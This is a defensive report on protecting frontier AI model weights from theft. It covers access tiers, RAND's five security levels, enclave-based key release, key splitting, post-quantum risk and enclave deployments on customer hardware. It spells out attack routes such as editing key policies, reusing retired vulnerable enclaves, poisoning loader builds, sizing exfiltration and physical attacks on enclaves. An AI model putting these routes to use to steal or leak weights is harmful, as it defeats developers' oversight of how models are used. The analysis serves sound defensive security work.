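# Access tiers for frontier model weights and limits on damage from theft

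## Model weights, three kinds of access, and what a theft gives away

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by its weights in one layer after another, and turns the result back into text. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer stores them in a large but otherwise ordinary file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

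Developers of frontier models (models that match or beat the most capable of their day) have to decide who can access a model's weights and how. Customers send questions and get answers. A few engineers control the keys that decrypt the weights. Researchers, and the programs they write, work with the weights directly. An attacker can exploit any of these kinds of access, and what the attacker can steal depends heavily on which one.

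### What a stolen file is worth

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. These figures are more than two years old, but the thief's advantage does not depend on their exact size.

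Besides hardware, the thief needs the model's architecture, the plan of which numbers to multiply together. RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. A developer can log queries, block dangerous ones and suspend an abusive customer because every query passes through its own servers. Queries to a stolen copy don't pass through those servers, so the developer can't supervise how it is used.

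A thief who takes only the weights does not get the training data, the source code or the know-how for building the next model, all of which a competitor would also want. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. Weights are a single digital object that a thief can take whole. RAND still considers them easier to guard than the architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and which many more people need to know. Most uses of the weights, by contrast, can go through an interface that makes copying hard.

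### Why a readable copy has to exist, and where

Encryption protects a weights file stored on a disk or crossing a network, but an ordinary chip needs the unencrypted numbers to do the model's multiplications. Some machine therefore has to hold the weights unencrypted while the model runs, and an attacker who can read that machine's memory can copy them without breaking any encryption.

Key management services, enclaves and attestation reduce this exposure. A key management service (KMS) stores decryption keys and uses or releases them according to a written policy. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a machine, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as protection for data in use, alongside the older protections for data in storage and in transit.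 Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the code an enclave is running, which a KMS can check before releasing a key.

Copies of a model's weights accumulate at every stage of its life. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the current weights, so that the run can resume after a crash. The final checkpoint goes into storage and is backed up. Researchers load the model to fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task) or to study its internals. The machines that serve users also hold copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in the memory of serving chips, notes that serving is spread over rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant sites, where the same checkpoint stays unchanged through millions of requests. Some copies run on a partner's cloud or on another organization's premises.

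RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route. A lab can guard its production servers well and still have its model stolen from a research machine where someone copied the weights for a week-long experiment. At the middle level of its scale, RAND calls for keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one copy each for training, research and production, with no way for staff to make another on their own.

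### How large the file is

The size follows from two numbers, the count of parameters (for this purpose, the same thing as weights) and the bits that each one takes up:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

One trillion parameters at 16 bits each take 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Developers often round the weights to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and the file shrinks in proportion.

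| Bits per parameter | File size for one trillion parameters | Time to send at a steady 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | about 4.4 hours |
| 8 | 1 TB | about 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | about 1.1 hours |

A frontier model's weights are much larger than a typical stolen customer database, and their size helps the defender. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes an attacker who already controls a serving machine and can read the weights there, but must still get them out over the network.

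The protection that large file sizes offer is less certain than the table suggests. RAND advises defenders to count every weight at 4 bits, whatever precision the developer uses, because a thief could use a 4-bit version and still get decent performance. It also warns that stealing part of a model may be enough. Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which different blocks of weights handle different inputs, and a quarter of such a model might already provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits, that is at most 200 gigabytes, which the same connection can transfer in under half an hour.

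### Three kinds of access

*Key custody* is the power to release the key that decrypts the weights, or to change the rule that decides who receives it. A security engineer who can edit the list of servers allowed to obtain the key has custody, even without ever opening the weights file. Some less obvious people have it too. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defense, someone in operations or the legal department may hold "break glass" access, an emergency override that can reach all the relevant keys. RAND's researchers were particularly worried about these overrides because they bypass the other defenses and because some of the departments that hold them know little about security.

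*Inference-only access* is permission to send inputs to a model and receive outputs, without reading its weights. Chatbot users have it, as do companies whose software calls the model over the internet. Most uses of a model need no more than this. Inference-only access still reveals some information about the model, because a customer can collect its answers over time and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

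*Insider access* is the ability to read unencrypted weights or to run code on the systems that hold them. A researcher who loads a model to trace how it arrives at an answer has insider access. Programs can have it too. The serving software reads every weight, and a third-party library can do so if it runs in the same process. RAND therefore applies the same restrictions to code that can access the weights as to people who can.

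This section uses three kinds of access to compare the practices of labs and governments, which have not agreed on such a ranking. People with other purposes divide access differently. For outside auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), gray-box access and white-box access (the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity), each including the one before, and adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, source code and logs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines black-, gray- and white-box access with the amount of information an evaluator receives to define levels AL1 to AL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) makes a single distinction, between systems that need direct access to weights (for training, inference, fine-tuning or research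 on internals) and systems that do not.

Those schemes suit their purposes, but they don't account well for keys, because they sort people or systems by how much of the model they can see or need to access. An administrator who manages the keys may be able to expose the whole model by mistake without having access to any of it.

Job titles are also a poor guide to access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines access by what a party can obtain rather than by institutional role, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. The same reasoning applies to theft. One person can hold two kinds of access at once, and these can be far more dangerous together than separately. Someone who can download the encrypted file but has no key can't read the weights, and a key custodian without the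 file has nothing to decrypt. An engineer with both permissions can make a readable copy alone, and so can an attacker who steals that engineer's login.

### Four questions for every case

Security arrangements for weights differ in many details, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. A "component" here can be an account, a person, a server, a chip or a supplier.

1. What does the attacker get from one compromised component?
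2. What else must fail before a readable copy exists?
3. Can the access be revoked?
4. What does the attacker keep afterwards?

This example uses a simple imaginary lab that encrypts its stored weights, keeps the keys in a separate key management service (KMS), serves customers over the internet and uses no enclaves.

| Compromised component | What the attacker gets | What else must fail | Can the lab revoke it? | What the attacker keeps |
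|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's password | Answers from the model | The barrier between the query interface and the server behind it | Yes, by closing the account | The answers collected so far |
| A login to backup storage | The encrypted file | The protection of the key | The login, yes; a downloaded file, no | An unreadable file, until a key turns up |
| A key administrator's account | Power over the release of the key | The protection of the encrypted file | The account, yes; an exported key, no | Any key exported in time |
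| Control of a serving machine | Readable weights in memory | Whatever limits or detects outgoing data | The machine, yes; a copy sent out, no | The model |

People tend to overrate revocation. Changing the key after a break-in protects files that the lab encrypts from then on, but someone who has an old encrypted file and the old key can still decrypt it.

An attack on one component can also weaken the protections on another. RAND gives the example of an attacker who compromises an employee's credentials and uses them to reset the counters that limit a customer's queries. The attacker can then distill the model through an inference-only account at a volume the lab never meant to allow, without touching the weights.

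RAND counts a security layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold with every other layer completely undermined. It asks for two such layers at the third of its five security levels, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. A key management service (KMS) and a storage login that both depend on the same administrator's password therefore count as one layer.

### RAND's five security levels

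The levels are based on a catalog of attacks. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal the weights. They range from everyday phishing to a military takeover and fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, abusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

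Experts then estimated how likely each of five grades of attacker would be to succeed at each attack against an average technology company. For example, according to the summary that RAND (2024) published with the report, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced states have more than an 80 percent chance. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably out of reach for the three weakest grades but feasible for states. Each security level corresponds to one grade of attacker.

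| Level | The attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and untargeted attacks sprayed at everyone |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and the lab's own disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they rank highest |

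The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the kinds of access defined above, because SL2 does not cover insider threats. A lab at SL2 may stop a competent hacker but still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that the available products and standard practices could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

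RAND's security scale is less exact than its numbering suggests. RAND offers the measures listed under each level as guidelines, not requirements. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The feasibility scores describe 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. When a level is assigned, strong defenses in one area do not offset weak ones in another, so heavy spending against hackers does not make up for an unlocked server room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless adapted the scale to algorithmic know-how in 2026, with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five levels.

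The scale grades how hard the weights are to steal. RAND deliberately left planning for the harm after a theft out of scope, so a lab's level helps in working out what else must fail for a theft to succeed, but it reveals almost nothing about what the attacker keeps.

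## Who holds the decryption key: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

A lab that encrypts its weights worries less about each copy of a two-terabyte file, but it has to guard the key, which is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. An attacker could photograph a key that short off a screen, so a cap on outgoing data won't prevent its theft. Security therefore depends on who can obtain the key and under what rule.

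*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out a design for that rule. Pattern Labs is a security company, since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The paper is a sketch for anyone building such a system and lists many possible mistakes. It does not describe Anthropic's own servers. It covers inference but not training or backups, although an insecure backup would defeat the whole design.

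Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker already controls everything outside the enclave: the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. This harsh assumption is useful because it treats theft of the encrypted file as a given, which leaves the enclave and the key to defend. In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked enclaves for weights, code and data fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. Irregular's researchers helped design the survey, so this support for enclaves isn't fully independent.

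### One key wrapped in another

The design uses envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key encrypts the data key. The encrypted, or "wrapped", data key can be kept in ordinary storage beside the weights because nobody can use it without unwrapping it first. The key encryption key stays inside the key management service (KMS).

Envelope encryption saves a great deal of traffic because the KMS only unwraps a 32-byte data key and returns it, and never handles the terabytes of weights. A lab can also change the key encryption key by rewrapping the data key, without re-encrypting the weights. Anyone who already has the data key can still use it, however. To keep them out of future copies, the lab would have to encrypt the weights again under a new data key.

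Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that with a KMS, reading the weights requires authorization under a policy rather than knowledge of the key. Keys are no longer stored in configuration files, and the policy becomes the main target for attackers. They also warn against protecting too many copies with one key, because anyone who stole it could decrypt them all. Weights are so large that a lab could also exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt under one key.

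### How the enclave gets the key

Inside the enclave runs a small program, the loader, which fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, and anyone may read its code. It reaches the outside world only through a tunnel to the host machine, which the attacker may control. The release of the key goes like this:

1. The loader takes in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
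2. It generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave's memory, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware produces an attestation document. The document contains the temporary public key and a set of measurements, which are short fingerprints of the loader, the operating system under it and the boot process. The hardware signs all of this with a key of its own.
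4. The loader sends the document and the wrapped data key to the KMS over an encrypted connection.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with those its policy allows.
6. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The temporary public key has to be inside the signed document because the host relays every message. An attacker on the host could try to substitute their own public key and read the reply, but that would invalidate the signature and the KMS would reject the request. Replaying an old document also fails, because decrypting the reply would require a private key that was lost when the old enclave shut down. So an attacker with full control of the host has an encrypted file, a wrapped key and a reply they can't decrypt.

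All of this depends on step 5. If the KMS validates signatures incorrectly, a malicious enclave can pass as the approved one. Someone who steals the hardware's signing key can forge attestations. Someone with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack the enclave itself.

AI chips complicate the design because the model runs on an accelerator, while many enclaves run on the main processor. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, support enclaves themselves. In the cleanest version, the KMS releases the key straight to the accelerator, and the processor passes along data it can't read. Otherwise, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. If the accelerator doesn't support enclaves, the weights travel to it from the processor unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede is not fully secure.

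### Three places for the KMS

The KMS itself has to run somewhere, and the three candidates differ mainly in what a single break-in yields.

| Where the KMS runs | A compromise that yields the key | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The host cloud's own key service | The lab's cloud administrator account, or the cloud provider | Nothing, if the encrypted weights sit in the same cloud |
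| A machine the model owner controls | That machine, or a flaw in its attestation check | The encrypted weights |
| Inside the enclave | The enclave's code or hardware | A way to send the weights out |

The cloud provider's own key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option, because some providers already support policies that name an enclave as the only permitted recipient. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use Amazon's cloud to illustrate the risk of relying on it. An attacker who has stolen the lab's administrator account searches the lab's storage, finds the encrypted weights and works out which key protects them. The key's policy allows only the approved enclave to decrypt, but the attacker can edit the policy to include themselves, and the KMS will then accept their decryption request.

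The attacker in this example bypasses the enclave, the attestation and the temporary keys, so nothing else has to fail. The lab can close the account as soon as it notices the attack, but the attacker keeps the data key and whatever they have downloaded.

Anyone who can edit the key policy, or grant themselves permission to edit it, can therefore in effect decrypt the weights. An audit might find that only one enclave, and no person, can decrypt them, even though a dozen administrators could quickly give themselves access. The "break glass" accounts that worried RAND's researchers should be counted with these administrators.

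The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, because it has physical and network access to its own key management service (KMS). Pattern Labs and Anthropic say more generally that if a party other than the model owner controls the KMS and only software restricts that party, it can decrypt the weights once it obtains the encrypted file.

Moving the KMS to a machine the lab controls separates the key from the file, so an attacker who steals the cloud account gets the encrypted file but not the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic claim that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", which seems too strong, because the lab's machine also has a policy that somebody administers. The move only prevents policy edits made through the cloud account, and that benefit disappears if the same company login opens both the cloud account and the lab's machine.

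The lab also takes on work that the cloud provider used to do. It has to protect the keys, secure a connection that may cross the internet, and write the attestation check correctly. The paper rates the key protection and the attestation check as potentially hard engineering. A key server that a few engineers maintain alongside their main work could easily be weaker than Amazon's, so this option looks better for a lab with a strong security team than for one without.

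In the third arrangement, the enclave generates the key itself, and the key never leaves it. Someone who steals a cloud account therefore doesn't get the key, and no administrator has it to hand over under pressure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this option. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key generated inside one is lost when it restarts. The workaround is to keep the enclave running indefinitely, with the key in its encrypted memory. If it does go down, nobody can read that copy of the weights, and the lab has to start again from another copy, which needs its own protection.

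Keeping the key and the weights in one enclave adds little risk, because an attacker who gets inside will find decrypted weights there anyway.

The leading labs do not seem to have reached those levels yet. In December 2026, Daily Sabah carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

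### Retired enclaves and poisoned builds

Attestation identifies a program without showing that the program is safe. Suppose a lab discovers that version 7 of its loader has a bug that lets an outsider run code inside the enclave. The lab switches to version 8 but leaves version 7's measurements in the KMS policy. An attacker who controls a host machine starts version 7 again. The hardware correctly attests to it, the KMS releases the key, and the attacker uses the bug to read the weights.

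In what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack, an attacker runs an old, vulnerable loader image that still has rights to the decryption key. The attacker needs only control of a host and a copy of the image, which nobody treated as secret, and doesn't have to steal a KMS password. To prevent this, whoever retires an enclave has to delete its key rights at the same time. An operator can also inspect an enclave running in debug mode, so if the KMS will release the key to a debug enclave, the weights are effectively available outside any enclave.

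A more patient attacker can target the machine that compiles the loader. Malicious code added there ends up in the official image. The lab then measures that image and enters the measurement in the KMS policy. After that, every check passes while each approved enclave leaks the weights.

The paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the enclave image, or the results will differ even when nobody has tampered with the build. If the build isn't reproducible, a party can instead use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source.

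Neither method catches malicious code in the source. If the attacker got in through a developer's workstation or a third-party library, every party compiles the same bad program and the results match. Shared build tools are another weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference in which J. P. Aumasson and L. Merino showed that the setup for an enclave toolkit downloaded its build tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced those tools with malware.

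An engineer who can change the loader without review can therefore also make a readable copy of the weights, even though they won't appear on any list of KMS permissions.

### Keeping the KMS offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS disconnected except when an enclave has to load the weights. If it is connected for half an hour a day, a stolen credential is useful about 2 percent of the time. They also want every decryption logged, and an illicit one is easier to spot when only a few are scheduled.

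Keeping the KMS offline except when a machine needs the key suits a model that runs on a few machines. A public service with thousands of machines restarts some of them at all hours, so its KMS would have to be online almost all the time. If the lab automates the connection, attackers can also target the switch that controls it. Disconnecting the KMS doesn't protect weights already loaded into an enclave's memory, because that enclave no longer needs the KMS.

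### Splitting the key among custodians

A lab can also divide custody among people, so that no one person can release the key. Secret sharing does this with some simple geometry. Draw a straight line on a graph and let the key be the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Give each of three custodians a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, so any two custodians can recover the key. A single point is consistent with every possible crossing height, so one custodian alone learns nothing. (Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, which makes all keys exactly equally likely.)

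To see what this buys, suppose that each custodian has a 5 percent chance of compromise over some period and that the three chances are independent. The figure is only illustrative. The attacker needs two of the three:

chance of failure = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two custodians are compromised, and the second covers all three being compromised. The total is about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single holder.

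| Who can release the key | Chance that an attacker can |
|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% |
| All three together | 0.01% |
| Any two of three, or one administrator account with its own 5% risk | 5.7% |

The second row shows what happens when a lab hands out full copies of the key for convenience. Requiring all three custodians protects best against theft, but a single lost share or unavailable custodian locks the lab out.

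The last row is the one to worry about. Say all three custodians sign in through the same company system, and one administrator can reset their passwords. An attacker with that account can impersonate any two of them:

chance of failure = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.057

With three custodians and a shared administrator, the lab is slightly worse off than it would be with one custodian and no such administrator. Even an administrator account with a 1 percent risk would raise the total risk from 0.7 to 1.7 percent. Other shared weaknesses, such as identical laptops with the same unpatched flaw, have the same effect. Vetting the custodians makes it harder to bribe or plant one, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the shared account.

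A lab can imitate a split key by setting a rule in its key management service (KMS) that two people must approve each release. But the key stays in one piece, so an attacker who steals the account of an administrator who can edit the rule could delete it and release the key alone. Secret sharing avoids this weakness because it splits the key itself, leaving no approval rule to delete.

Either way, the protection ends once two custodians combine their shares. Some machine then holds the complete key, and soon afterwards an enclave holds readable weights. An attacker inside that enclave gains just as much whether one person approved the release or ten did. Suppose the attacker already has the encrypted file and a 3 percent chance of reading the weights from a running system. With one custodian, the chance of losing the model through either the key or the running system is about 7.9 percent.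 Requiring any two of three custodians lowers it to 3.7 percent, but adding more custodians cannot bring it below 3 percent.

It is also impractical for people to approve every restart of a serving machine, since restarts can happen at any hour. Multiple custodians are probably more useful for controlling changes to the policy. The KMS would release keys to approved enclaves automatically, but changing the list of approved enclaves would take two people. That would have stopped the attacker with the stolen Amazon account, provided that the account could not also remove the two-person rule.

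### Stealing the file now, decrypting it later

Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the theft of an encrypted file as a loss even when the thief has no key, because the thief can store the file until it can be decrypted, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A mathematical breakthrough, a quantum computer, or a break-in to the KMS could make decryption possible.

Theft of an old key gets less attention than the other risks and may be the most likely. Labs keep old keys because they need them to open their own backups. A thief who copied an encrypted backup two years ago could therefore still decrypt it if an administrator's account with access to the key is compromised today. The lab's one good defense is to destroy every copy of the key once it no longer needs the old file, which makes the stolen file useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. The lab has no comparable defense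 if the stolen copy is unencrypted.

A stolen model loses value while the thief waits, since a model that leads the field today may be unremarkable in five years. But its commercial value falls faster than its potential for harm, because a model that could help someone build a weapon when it was stolen can still do so later.

### What the NSA's warning of December 2026 concerns

In late 2026 it began to look as if some of these thieves might not have to wait long. On December 2, the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers and are designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reported that the agency was reacting to discoveries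 by AI companies, which it called a "significant threat" in combination with quantum computing.

On the same day, the NSA signed a calmer statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They confirmed that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that one text was about what attackers can do today, while the other was about whether the encryption on data they are collecting now will last as long as the data must stay secret.

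The risk to encrypted weights depends mainly on which algorithms are affected, and the joint statement named none. OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that the official post-quantum standards do not share them. They declined to publish their methods.

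The best clues suggest that elliptic curves, which underlie much of today's public-key cryptography, are affected. NBC News, relayed in Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, cited one unnamed person who identified two widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519, and excluded RSA, the other common public-key method. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's advisory similarly. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA was affected too. None of this is official confirmation.

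Quantum computers were already a separate threat to elliptic curves. Earlier in 2026, Valsorda's *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* described a Google paper that sharply lowered the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break 256-bit curves.

A weights file is normally encrypted with a different kind of cryptography, a symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The usual choice is AES with 256-bit keys. NSA (2024) lists AES-256 among its quantum-resistant algorithms for all classification levels. In slides from March, Stern (2026) repeats the list and anticipates no major revisions. NSA issued its warning after those slides, but it told agencies to prioritize the same list, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. NSA would be unlikely to tell agencies to adopt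 AES-256 if it had lost confidence in the cipher. So nothing public suggests that someone holding only an AES-encrypted weights file is now closer to reading it.

The release of the key is more exposed, because it depends on public-key cryptography at several points.

| Part of the design | Kind of cryptography | What a break would give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted with the data key | Symmetric | The weights |
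| Wrapped data key in storage | Symmetric or public-key, depending on the KMS | The data key, if they have copied the wrapped one |
| Data key on its way to the enclave | Public-key | The data key, if they have recorded the traffic |
| Attestation signature | Public-key | A fake enclave that the KMS accepts |

The third row matters most for theft that has already happened. An attacker who controlled a host machine in 2026 could have copied the encrypted weights and recorded the KMS reply containing the data key. That reply is protected by two layers, the encrypted connection and the enclave's temporary key. If both use one of the affected curves, a single mathematical weakness breaks both, and the attacker can decrypt the weights without breaking AES.

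An attacker can't use a forged attestation until they are able to forge one, so a lab that upgrades before then loses nothing to forgery. Upgrading in time may be difficult, however, because the signing key sits in hardware. According to MeriTalk, the agency warned that such hardware can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so a lab might have to replace machines.

Anthropic had published a separate result on November 30, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic said the two findings are unrelated, and the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Head Topics.

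OpenAI and Anthropic have brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. The migration protects key releases made after it, but not earlier ones that someone has already recorded. Destroying the lab's copy of the key won't help, because the recording contains another copy. The lab can still re-encrypt the weights under a new data key, so that the recorded key won't decrypt any copy stolen afterwards.

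## Encrypted weights on hardware the developer does not control

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the host machine as hostile because someone might break into it. When a customer or a cloud company owns the machine, the owner may be the attacker. An owner doesn't have to steal an administrator's password, and can open the server's case at any time.

Labs have commercial reasons to take this risk. Many companies want to run AI on machines they control, so that confidential data never leaves them. A lab can't offer this if it protects its weights by serving the model only over the internet, and if it hands over unencrypted weights, it loses control of the model. NVIDIA, which makes most of the world's AI accelerators, has published a reference architecture (a worked design for other companies to adapt) intended to protect both the data and the weights. In the version last updated in June 2026,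 the lab delivers an encrypted model to the customer's machine, and a key service releases the key only to approved software in an enclave.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves let different parties run a chip, secure it, and control the data on it. When a lab deploys encrypted weights in an enclave on a customer's hardware, the customer runs the chips, the lab controls the weights, and the chipmakers provide the security. The lab no longer has to trust the customer's administrators, but it must trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD.

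NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a marketing page, lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using this technology to protect proprietary weights on companies' own premises. That suggests there is demand, but it is little evidence of how well the protection works.

### Who may hold what

The lab builds and signs a guest image containing an operating system and the software that runs the model. The infrastructure operator starts it as a confidential virtual machine, an enclave big enough for a whole operating system. The virtual machine receives the key after attestation, much as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, except that both the main processor and the GPU must attest. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

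NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties.

| Party | Its job | What it must not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the lab) | Define the approved software and protect the model | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| Data owner (the customer) | Decide which data may go in and what to log or keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys or model internals |
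| Infrastructure operator | Keep the machines running and launch the enclave correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or the enclave's decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the enclave software | Make the enclave and its measurements work, and patch them | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | Build the application and control who can use it | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
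| Key-release authority | Enforce the release policy and audit it | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Supply permitted inputs | Model internals or administrative control |

The customer may well be the data owner, the infrastructure operator and the application developer at once. That doesn't endanger the weights, because none of those roles gives it access to the key.

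Control over key release has to stay separate from control of the hardware. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the lab put its keys and release policy in a KMS on the customer's premises. If the customer's own staff administer that KMS, they can edit the policy and release the key to themselves, just as an attacker with a stolen cloud administrator account could. The lab, or someone it trusts, therefore has to administer the KMS, even though the machine is in the customer's building.

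NVIDIA also describes an arrangement for labs that rent whole machines from a cloud company and run their own host software on them. The arrangement places the lab's host administrators inside the trust boundary and the cloud company outside it, so it protects the weights from the cloud company but not from the lab's own staff.

### What the design stops and what it assumes

A host administrator, or an outsider who has taken over the host operating system, should get nothing readable by inspecting the enclave's memory, attaching a debugger to it or copying the weights off the disk.

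NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against vulnerable model-serving code inside the enclave, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels (leaks through indirect signals such as timing) or physical attack. The infrastructure operator can also switch off the machine at any time.

The design assumes that the chips are sound, that attestation is correct and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Guards and cameras make tampering difficult in a lab's own data center, but the guards on a customer's premises work for the customer, so the developer can't rely on them to prevent it.

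Outsiders can check the other two assumptions only in part. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's GPU protections, calls them a major step forward but finds that proprietary components still hamper analysis. It also reports that some messages to the GPU had their contents encrypted but not the queue information around them. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a service that uses similar hardware to protect customers' prompts, also states that some of the firmware is closed source and that outsiders can't audit it.

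Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 does not but the newer B100 does. *CloakLM* reports that both generations restrict access to the memory but do not encrypt it, because encryption would slow every calculation. If the memory is unencrypted, someone who managed to probe it directly could read the weights even with the enclave working as designed. Probing it should be harder than tapping the main processor's memory, because GPU memory sits in the same package as the chip.

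The size of the protected area is also a limit. According to *CloakLM*, NVIDIA's largest protected domain covers a single rack, and traffic between racks falls outside it. A model spread over many machines is not fully protected if even one of them lacks enclave support.

### Published attacks on enclave hardware

Two physical attacks published in 2025 showed that breaking a server's enclave costs far less than people had assumed. Both place a small device between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced the first, Battering RAM, in September. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the second, which a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed in October. Earlier work had put the equipment cost at around $170,000, but the Georgia Tech and Purdue team built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts.

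Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, which its discoverers say works every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the other, an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave products, SEV and SEV-SNP are AMD's, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

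| Attack | Affected products | Access and cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard; under €50 | Data in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD enclave |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Full access to the enclave's memory; forged attestations |
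| EPYC Milan attack | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | The root secret behind the chip's attestation key |

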